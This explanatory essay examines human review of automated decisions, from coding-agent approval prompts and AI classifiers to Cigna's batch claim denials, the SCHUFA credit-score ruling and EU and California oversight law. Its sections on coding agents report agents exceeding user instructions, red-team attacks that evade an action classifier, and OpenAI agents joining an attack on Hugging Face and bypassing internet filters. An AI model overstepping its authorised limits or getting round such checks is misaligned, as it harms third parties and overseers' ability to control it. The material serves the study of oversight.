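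In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier (the model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes proposed for a shared project), the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. The classifier is therefore weak at judging consent, which users could judge well if they were paying attention, because they know what they meant by the request.

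Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent from influencing the decision with a bad argument and protects the classifier from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the AI in a web page or file. However, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

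Auto-review gives its reviewer more to read. The reviewer is a second Codex agent that normally sees the first agent's messages and the results of its commands, but not its private reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network, and the reviewer examines only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a diagram of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the other seven and stopped to ask the user about three.

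Under the old arrangement, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody. At ten seconds each, they would have taken two hours of reading and clicking, and the agent would have waited whenever the person was away from the screen.

The person gets involved again mainly when the check keeps refusing actions. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If it is running without anyone to answer, the program ends instead. Auto-review stops the agent's current work after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

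The check can sometimes block an action the user wants. A Codex user can approve one refused action for a second attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the organisation's policy does not let users make that decision. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

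### What a 97% approval rate shows

The main argument for removing the prompts is that people hardly ever refuse them. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval.

As with the delivery company's dispatcher, a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it examines, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, and Trębacz and colleagues count this as a success. They measured it partly on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand, so the test assumes that those approvals were right, though they also warn that people approve commands they do not fully understand.

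The 39% figure is also hard to interpret. A programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does too much at once, neither of which makes it dangerous. Someone who wants to see a plan has also chosen to read it. The figure shows that people use judgement when deciding what they want built, but not that they would notice one harmful step. A plan to "remove old branches" could sound sensible while the command that carries it out deletes a colleague's work.

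Users' own settings are stronger evidence that review was disappearing. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands skip the approval prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about a kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

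OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. A sizeable minority allowed every command that began with "python", and one person had a standing rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off.

These users removed human review to save their own time, before any employer asked them to. In the decision rule for review, the reviewer bears the burden of checking and delay, and feels every interruption immediately but may never experience the rare loss. Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because the approval prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks altogether.

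Auto mode was a large improvement for programmers who had switched off the prompts, because it added a check, even though its classifier missed 17% of overstepping actions. It removed a check for programmers who read every command carefully, and Anthropic conceded that for them it was "arguably a regression".

### The dangerous command that most testers approved

To find out how carefully people read approval prompts, Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

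Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
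| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone would have stopped. In the earlier example, where errors cost a firm $10 per recommendation on average, the person's contribution is worth about six cents, while the review costs $5.

The testers were also worse at catching commands the classifier missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, and most of the commands they refused were ones it also blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six.

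Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Each session contained a single planted command among many harmless ones, so the fall resembles the results for rare targets in mammograms and baggage scans. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference.

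Several features of the study limit what it shows about programmers at work. Anthropic sells the classifier, chose the measure and published the result. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the classifier's real failures involved subtler questions of consent. The results also omit how many harmless commands the testers refused.

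The experiment compared the classifier with people who had to answer every prompt. It did not test an arrangement that might suit people better, in which a model approves routine actions and sends only sensitive ones to a person. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building such a tool with a small AI model, but dropped the project when auto mode appeared. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Zhou's model approved about 90% of actions by itself. A person who saw only the other 10% would meet dangerous commands more often and have more time for each, much like radiologists reading a list of high-risk images.

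A better catch rate reduces harm only if the number of risky actions does not grow too fast. In the formula N × b × (1 − c), replacing these testers with the classifier cuts the share of bad actions that get through from 86% to 11%, so the agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many actions to cancel the benefit. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, but it does not necessarily perform nine times as many actions. Among corporate customers, people who used auto mode merged about 25% more pull requests than people who did not, though keen adopters may have produced more anyway. If risky actions grew in proportion, far fewer harmful ones would get through than before.

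### Evidence from real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This comparison is weaker than the tester study. The flagged sessions are not a random sample, since they came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm, and nobody assigned users to a mode. The result also depends on how many sessions in each mode did not trigger a flag. Suppose the safety systems flagged one manual session in 300 but one auto mode session in 100. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in about 0.021% of all manual sessions and 0.024% of all auto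 mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tested the classifier by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to evade the classifier, so these rates don't estimate how often it misses attacks in ordinary use.

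Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection attacks, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result. The check made a much bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review cut successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before the results came out.

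Even when no attacker is involved, how often agents exceed their instructions depends partly on what their developers tell them. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products and six models. Removing one sentence about obtaining the user's consent raised the share of tests in which Claude Code exceeded its instructions from 0% to 17.1%. The rate was between 0.2% and 4.5% for OpenHands, which is built around asking permission to continue, and between 5.4% and 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

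Telling a coding assistant to seek consent can therefore prevent some bad actions before any reviewer sees them. But it also leads the assistant to ask more questions, which the developers of auto mode and Auto-review were trying to reduce.

### Whether oversight moved or stopped

Anthropic's explanation is that people have changed how they supervise agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study that mostly used data from before auto mode, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had completed about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

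Beginners appear to approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In the terms of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, users move from approver towards observer as they gain experience. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

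Some engineers use auto mode in ways that support this view. Zhou uses it for all his own coding but checks every comment himself when Claude reviews a colleague's work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, goes back to verifying each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three kept human review where a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect somebody else, as the decision rule recommends. But Vorwerck interviewed them for Anthropic's own blog, so they are probably among the company's more careful and satisfied customers.

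The interruption totals are less reassuring than they look, because most interruptions seem to have been about getting the work done, though some may have prevented harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic measured the catch rate of prompts, but nobody has done so for interruptions.

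Beginners can also stop Claude by refusing an approval prompt, but experienced users who have turned off these prompts cannot. Some of the increase in interruptions may replace those refusals. If experienced users' turns also contain more actions, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns could mean fewer interruptions per action.

Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These were unusually heavy users, and some probably trusted the agent from the start, so Anthropic's study does not prove that the same person grows more trusting with practice.

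Longer work leaves less room for human review. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady across Anthropic's model releases, so better models alone do not explain it. In other companies' uses of Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. These figures are upper limits because the AI model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, reports that people were little involved in more than 80% of long-running turns, based on the analytics company's own data.

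Users may not keep paying attention to plans. Vonk stopped using plan mode, in which Claude presents a plan before it starts, when he moved all his work to auto mode. He is only one developer, but he gave up the kind of review that people seemed to take most seriously.

The agent's own questions provide some oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. These questions help when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but in the classifier misses that Anthropic examined, the agent had gone ahead with something it should have asked about.

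### Review of the finished code

A programmer who doesn't check individual commands can still read the resulting code before it reaches customers. In many companies, a colleague must approve each pull request, so human review of the result could make up for the lack of review during the work. But this review takes time. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the median wait for a first review was often several hours, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Cloudflare now uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers on a change, and they can approve clean code or block changes with serious problems.

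Coding agents have made the queue of code awaiting review much longer. When Anthropic launched its AI code reviewer in March 2026, it said many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads", according to The Hans India's *Anthropic Introduces AI-Powered Code Review to Ease Developer Workloads*. Anthropic's engineers were producing 200% more code than a year earlier. At that point, the company still emphasised that engineers would approve or reject each change after reading the AI's comments.

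By the autumn, Anthropic's Claude Code team no longer required human approval for every change. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post that Anthropic published in October, describes the new process. AI reviewers check each pull request for bugs and security problems, and a classifier sorts it by risk. A low-risk change, such as new wording or a feature for internal use, needs no human approval if it passes the automated checks. An ordinary product change needs one person's approval, and the riskiest changes need two.

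The volume of code changes explains much of this decision. The number entering Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Reading 30,000 changes for five minutes each would take 2,500 hours a day, the full working day of more than 300 people.

Between June and September, the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reversed fell by over 40%. The team tracks reversals and incidents because an increase would mean it had only moved human effort from reading code to repairing it. The fall is good evidence that review by risk did not cause an obvious decline in quality. But people reverse only the mistakes they notice, and the team also changed its tests, AI reviewers and release process. The AI models may also have improved, so the figures cannot show what would have happened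 if people had kept reading every change.

Software is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision because programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare two versions and usually restore the old one. According to Anthropic's autonomy study, checking an AI's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust there. The extra effort could also make human review in those fields more expensive, giving organisations a stronger reason to reduce it.

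### When OpenAI took the tools away

A developer may also restrict its agents after something goes wrong, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

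On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

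Approval prompts would have been impractical in these settings. The agents in the July test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than a few supervisors could have read. Auto-review would not have been a complete solution either. It examines only the actions an agent asks to take outside its sandbox, and an agent that finds a gap in the sandbox does not need to ask. Trębacz and colleagues had warned in April that Auto-review was not reliable against a model that hides its intentions.

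OpenAI therefore removed the means of acting instead of restoring human approval for each action. This was expensive for a company competing to release better models, but another attack on an outside organisation could have cost it far more. At the end of September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

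## Insurance denials and credit scores under the law

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so insurers often cannot drop their reviewers as easily as a programmer can switch off approval prompts. European law also restricts decisions that software makes alone about matters such as loans. Rules like these can keep a person in a job that a firm would otherwise cut to save money, but the firm still has a reason to make the check as quick and cheap as possible. Courts have had to work out who or what really made the decision in cases about the American insurer Cigna and the German credit agency SCHUFA.

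### Refusing claims in batches

Cigna uses a system named PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for about 50 common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. For each one, it keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify it. A doctor's bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and the software compares them after the patient has had the treatment:

```
for each bill for a listed test or treatment:
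    if the diagnosis code is on the approved list:
        pay the bill
    else:
        put the claim in a batch for refusal
a medical director signs the whole batch
```

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former staff to investigate the insurer Cigna. They reported that its medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

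The 300,000 refusals took 100 hours of doctors' time, at 1.2 seconds each. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over the same two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that period, about a week's work at the average speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

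Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said the reason was cost. Usually, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it, and former executives said a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay for them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If a full review had cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost $3.6 million, so it would have been cheaper to keep paying them.

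On this account, Cigna had paid every claim for the nerve test without anyone examining it, so PxDx did not replace careful review by doctors. Once the test was on the list, still nobody examined the claims, but Cigna refused those whose codes did not match. A doctor signed each refusal because refusals on medical grounds required one.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

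Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. PBS News Hour reported from federal data that customers of American insurers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021. An insurer therefore learns about, and pays for, few of its wrong refusals.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna responded that the story was "riddled with factual errors" and described PxDx as a way of paying doctors faster. The company said it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the system. If that share held in the two months that ProPublica examined, the 300,000 refusals came from about five million claims, and Cigna paid the other 4.7 million without human review. Automatic payment doesn't hurt patients, and when the software pays a bill by mistake, Cigna or the employer whose plan it runs bears the loss.

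Cigna also pointed out that the patients had already received treatment and that their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It said most patients would owe nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused claim. But then the doctor who provided the test bears the loss, and Cigna has no more reason than before to avoid mistakes.

Cigna said that its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, but Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. Cigna also maintained that PxDx involves no algorithm or AI, and repeated in its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025), that PxDx is not an "algorithm". A program that matches codes is much simpler than a neural network and easier to inspect. However, it uses almost no information about the patient, which makes a doctor's examination more useful.

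In May 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, wrote to Cigna about PxDx. She compared it with the process in which an insurer must approve treatment in advance. According to ProPublica, about 80% of certain refusals in that process were overturned when challenged. If PxDx refusals were overturned at a similar rate, she wrote, patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover. But people are more likely to challenge a refusal when they have a good case, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower.

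### A doctor who "pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on whether the case could continue. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they describe a violation of the law.

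The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this promise because its doctors could approve or refuse each claim. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, holding that the promise cannot mean that an algorithm may decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

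Under the ruling, rubber-stamp approval does not count as approval, but the plaintiffs still have to prove the facts. Three of the six patients lost the part of their case that concerned PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces its own letter. Cigna had no such letters for those three, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Another plaintiff did not learn that Cigna used PxDx on patients' claims until he read about it in ProPublica. People who never see how a firm reached its decision will struggle to show that no person made it.

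Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits, though he let them try again. The surviving claims concern how Cigna handles refusals, and the plaintiffs want the court to order Cigna to change its practice and return money.

By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the case had two named plaintiffs left, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides proposed that the patients ask on 29 October for permission to represent everyone in the same position. The trial is currently set for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. In a similar case under way in Connecticut, Cigna argued in 2024 that the suit rested on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors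 did what the patients allege.

### What California requires of a clinician

California changed its rules while the lawsuit was going on. The older law already required a licensed professional to make any refusal on medical grounds, but did not spell out what that person had to look at when software had done the sorting. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) filled the gap. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering:

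- what the patient's own doctor recommended;
- the patient's medical history, where it is relevant;
- the patient's individual circumstances.

These requirements also cover reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx operates. The software must use the patient's own clinical information where applicable and may not rely solely on data about a group. State officials may inspect it, and the insurer must periodically check how well it performs. Under existing law, refusal letters to the doctor who requested the care must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

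The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer can presumably keep paying matching claims automatically. This puts the expensive human check on denials, where a mistake would harm the patient. The insurer has its own reasons to check for mistaken approvals.

SB 1120 does not set a minimum time for a review or require insurers to measure how many wrong refusals their doctors stop. A doctor could open each file, glance at the three things on the list and follow the software anyway. Officials could easily detect reviews that averaged 1.2 seconds, but if reviews averaged two minutes, they would have to examine the decisions themselves. State insurance law also generally does not apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan.

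Cigna had argued that federal law on employee benefits overrode California's rule requiring a licensed professional to make these decisions. Drozd disagreed in his ruling, partly because the rule changes the bargains insurers and customers can make. A Californian can no longer accept decisions by "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional in return for a lower premium. He added that the rule probably leads insurers to pay more claims. Every customer therefore pays something for the review, and an insurer can't undercut its rivals by dropping the review.

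### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA computes a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, and sells it to lenders. A German lender refused credit to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving such a score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the calculation and to erase data that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said it only passed information to its customers, which made the decisions themselves. OQ took the matter to the data protection authority and then to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

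The outcome of the dispute depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret the article. Article 22 applies only if the answer to each of three questions is yes. The table shows why it mattered which firm's conduct the Court examined.

| Question under Article 22 | The lender's refusal | SCHUFA's score, as the Court saw it |
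|---|---|---|
| Is it a decision about a person? | Yes | Yes, if a lender draws strongly on it |
| Does it rest solely on automated processing? | No, if an employee really decides | Yes |
| Does it have legal or similarly serious effects? | Yes | Yes, because a poor score almost always led to refusal |

Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers, because a firm could try to avoid the article by adding a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA's position went further, because that person worked for another company, the lender. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had made no decision itself, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the explanation due after an automated decision. The lender would have owed one but could not have given it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

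In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract (as quoted by Michalsons). The National Law Review explains that it is enough for the score to make the person ineligible in practice, even if it doesn't trigger the refusal automatically. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

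A firm may let software make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law that protects the person's interests authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores. It doubted that the German provision was valid, and Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* adds that national law may not settle in advance how to balance the interests in each case.

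In Karnofsky's terms, SCHUFA's software performs step 1 and displays the result, and somebody else carries out step 2. The Court still treated the score as the decision because lenders usually followed it. The same score could therefore be advice when one lender uses it and a decision when another does. A firm that sells a planning tool can't escape the law by giving the tool no means of acting, and the firm may not know how closely its customers follow the tool's advice.

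The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. A loan officer who follows the score 97 times in 100 may still be reading every file, so the rate of agreement would be less useful evidence than how long the officer spent and what they could see besides the score. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

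In February 2025 the Court ruled on a related question in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the agency claims this would reveal a trade secret, it must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests.

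### Proposals to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move away from the article's current general ban with listed exceptions. The proposal would have let a firm rely on the contract exception even where a person could make the decision instead, which would have settled a dispute about the word "necessary" in favour of automation.

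The campaign network European Digital Rights opposed the change in a position paper (EDRi, 2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it then welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, because the draft had apparently dropped the change. That draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), was only a starting point for negotiation, so the final law could still differ.

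Britain went further than the Commission in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaces Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR and allows most automated decisions, but keeps tight restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. A firm must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so these safeguards should still apply when a person merely signs off on the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

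Firms that are allowed to automate openly have less reason to employ somebody just to sign off on automated decisions. But the safeguards in the British law mostly apply after the decision and depend on the person affected noticing a mistake and objecting. Cigna estimated that one patient in twenty would appeal, which suggests that such a system could leave many mistakes uncorrected.

### A law that names automation bias

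The EU's AI Act deals with the quality of review more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software that scores people's creditworthiness or sets the price of their health insurance. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

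Awareness is a weak remedy, since the flight simulator students who were told to verify the aid's instructions did little better than the others. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. This may work better than the simulator's pairs of students, who watched the same screen together. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure what share of errors the overseers catch, so a developer could supply a clear manual, a warning and a stop button without anyone knowing whether the oversight worked.

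These duties were due to apply to credit scoring in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that on 13 May 2026 member states' representatives confirmed an agreement to amend the Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July. They postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

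### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of governments' algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff be free to override it, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argued that all of them assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, and that the evidence shows they mostly cannot.

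Green also claims that such policies do harm. An agency that could not defend using a flawed algorithm on its own can adopt it by promising that a person will have the final say. This reassures the public without improving the algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved it. Cigna's letters fit this description in one respect, since a doctor's signature made the result of a code comparison look like a medical judgement. California's requirement to name the responsible professional could also direct a patient's anger at a doctor whose employer sets the pace of work.

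Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision in question and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. Under this approach, Cigna could not have relied on its medical directors without first testing how many wrong refusals they stopped. Green wrote about governments, though, and public approval is harder to arrange for a private insurer because it has competitors and trade secrets.

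His objection is strong against rules that only require a person to be present. It is weaker against SB 1120, which specifies what the person must consider, and against the SCHUFA ruling, which depends on what happens in practice. Courts can recognise some violations of these rules. But the rules still depend on people being able to spot errors once they look, and in the mammogram experiment even the most experienced radiologists usually followed wrong suggestions.

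### Making the firm pay

Another answer to Green is to make firms pay for wrong decisions, however they reach them. Under the earlier decision rule, a fully liable firm keeps a reviewer who catches enough errors to be worth the cost. If the reviewer catches too few, the firm might buy a better automated check or use the software for fewer decisions. Liability therefore does not rely on the assumption Green attacks, that people are good at review. Oversight rules can conflict with liability because SB 1120 requires a doctor's decision even if another check would catch more mistakes.

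Under California's Civil Code, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused harm autonomously, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. An injured person still has to show that the company is legally responsible for the harm.

Liability deters insurers only if the people they injure complain. Suppose an insurer saves $350 by wrongly denying a claim, 5% of patients appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The insurer pays back an average of $17.50 per denial and keeps $332.50, before the cost of handling appeals. The gain would disappear only if each successful appeal cost the insurer 20 times the value of the claim, or 500 times at the national appeal rate of 0.2%. Class actions, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, can reduce this gain, but they are slow, as the case against Cigna shows.

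Mistaken credit refusals are harder to prove than mistaken insurance denials. A patient can show that a test was necessary, but an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it, so nobody can prove that the refusal was a mistake. Lenders see which of their borrowers default, but they don't find out which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Audits can supply some of the missing evidence. ProPublica was able to calculate the 1.2 seconds because Cigna kept records of its doctors' speed. A regulator could require every insurer to keep such records, and could have independent doctors examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, to estimate the error rate without depending on which patients complain. Lenders could approve a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse and see how many repay, although they would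 lose money on some of the loans.

### Enforcement so far

Several European regulators have fined firms over automated decisions, mostly for failing to explain them. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for not giving specific reasons when its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit record and a high regular income. Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 in a similar case involving several customers. In 2024 Italy's authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly because riders had no way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions.

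These fines support the claim that regulators can make automation more expensive, but the Berlin and Hamburg fines do not show that regulators can improve review, because a bank can satisfy a demand for reasons just by writing better letters. In the United States, Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that California's insurance department began investigating PxDx with other states' regulators in 2023, but the private lawsuits have produced the fullest public test of Cigna's argument.

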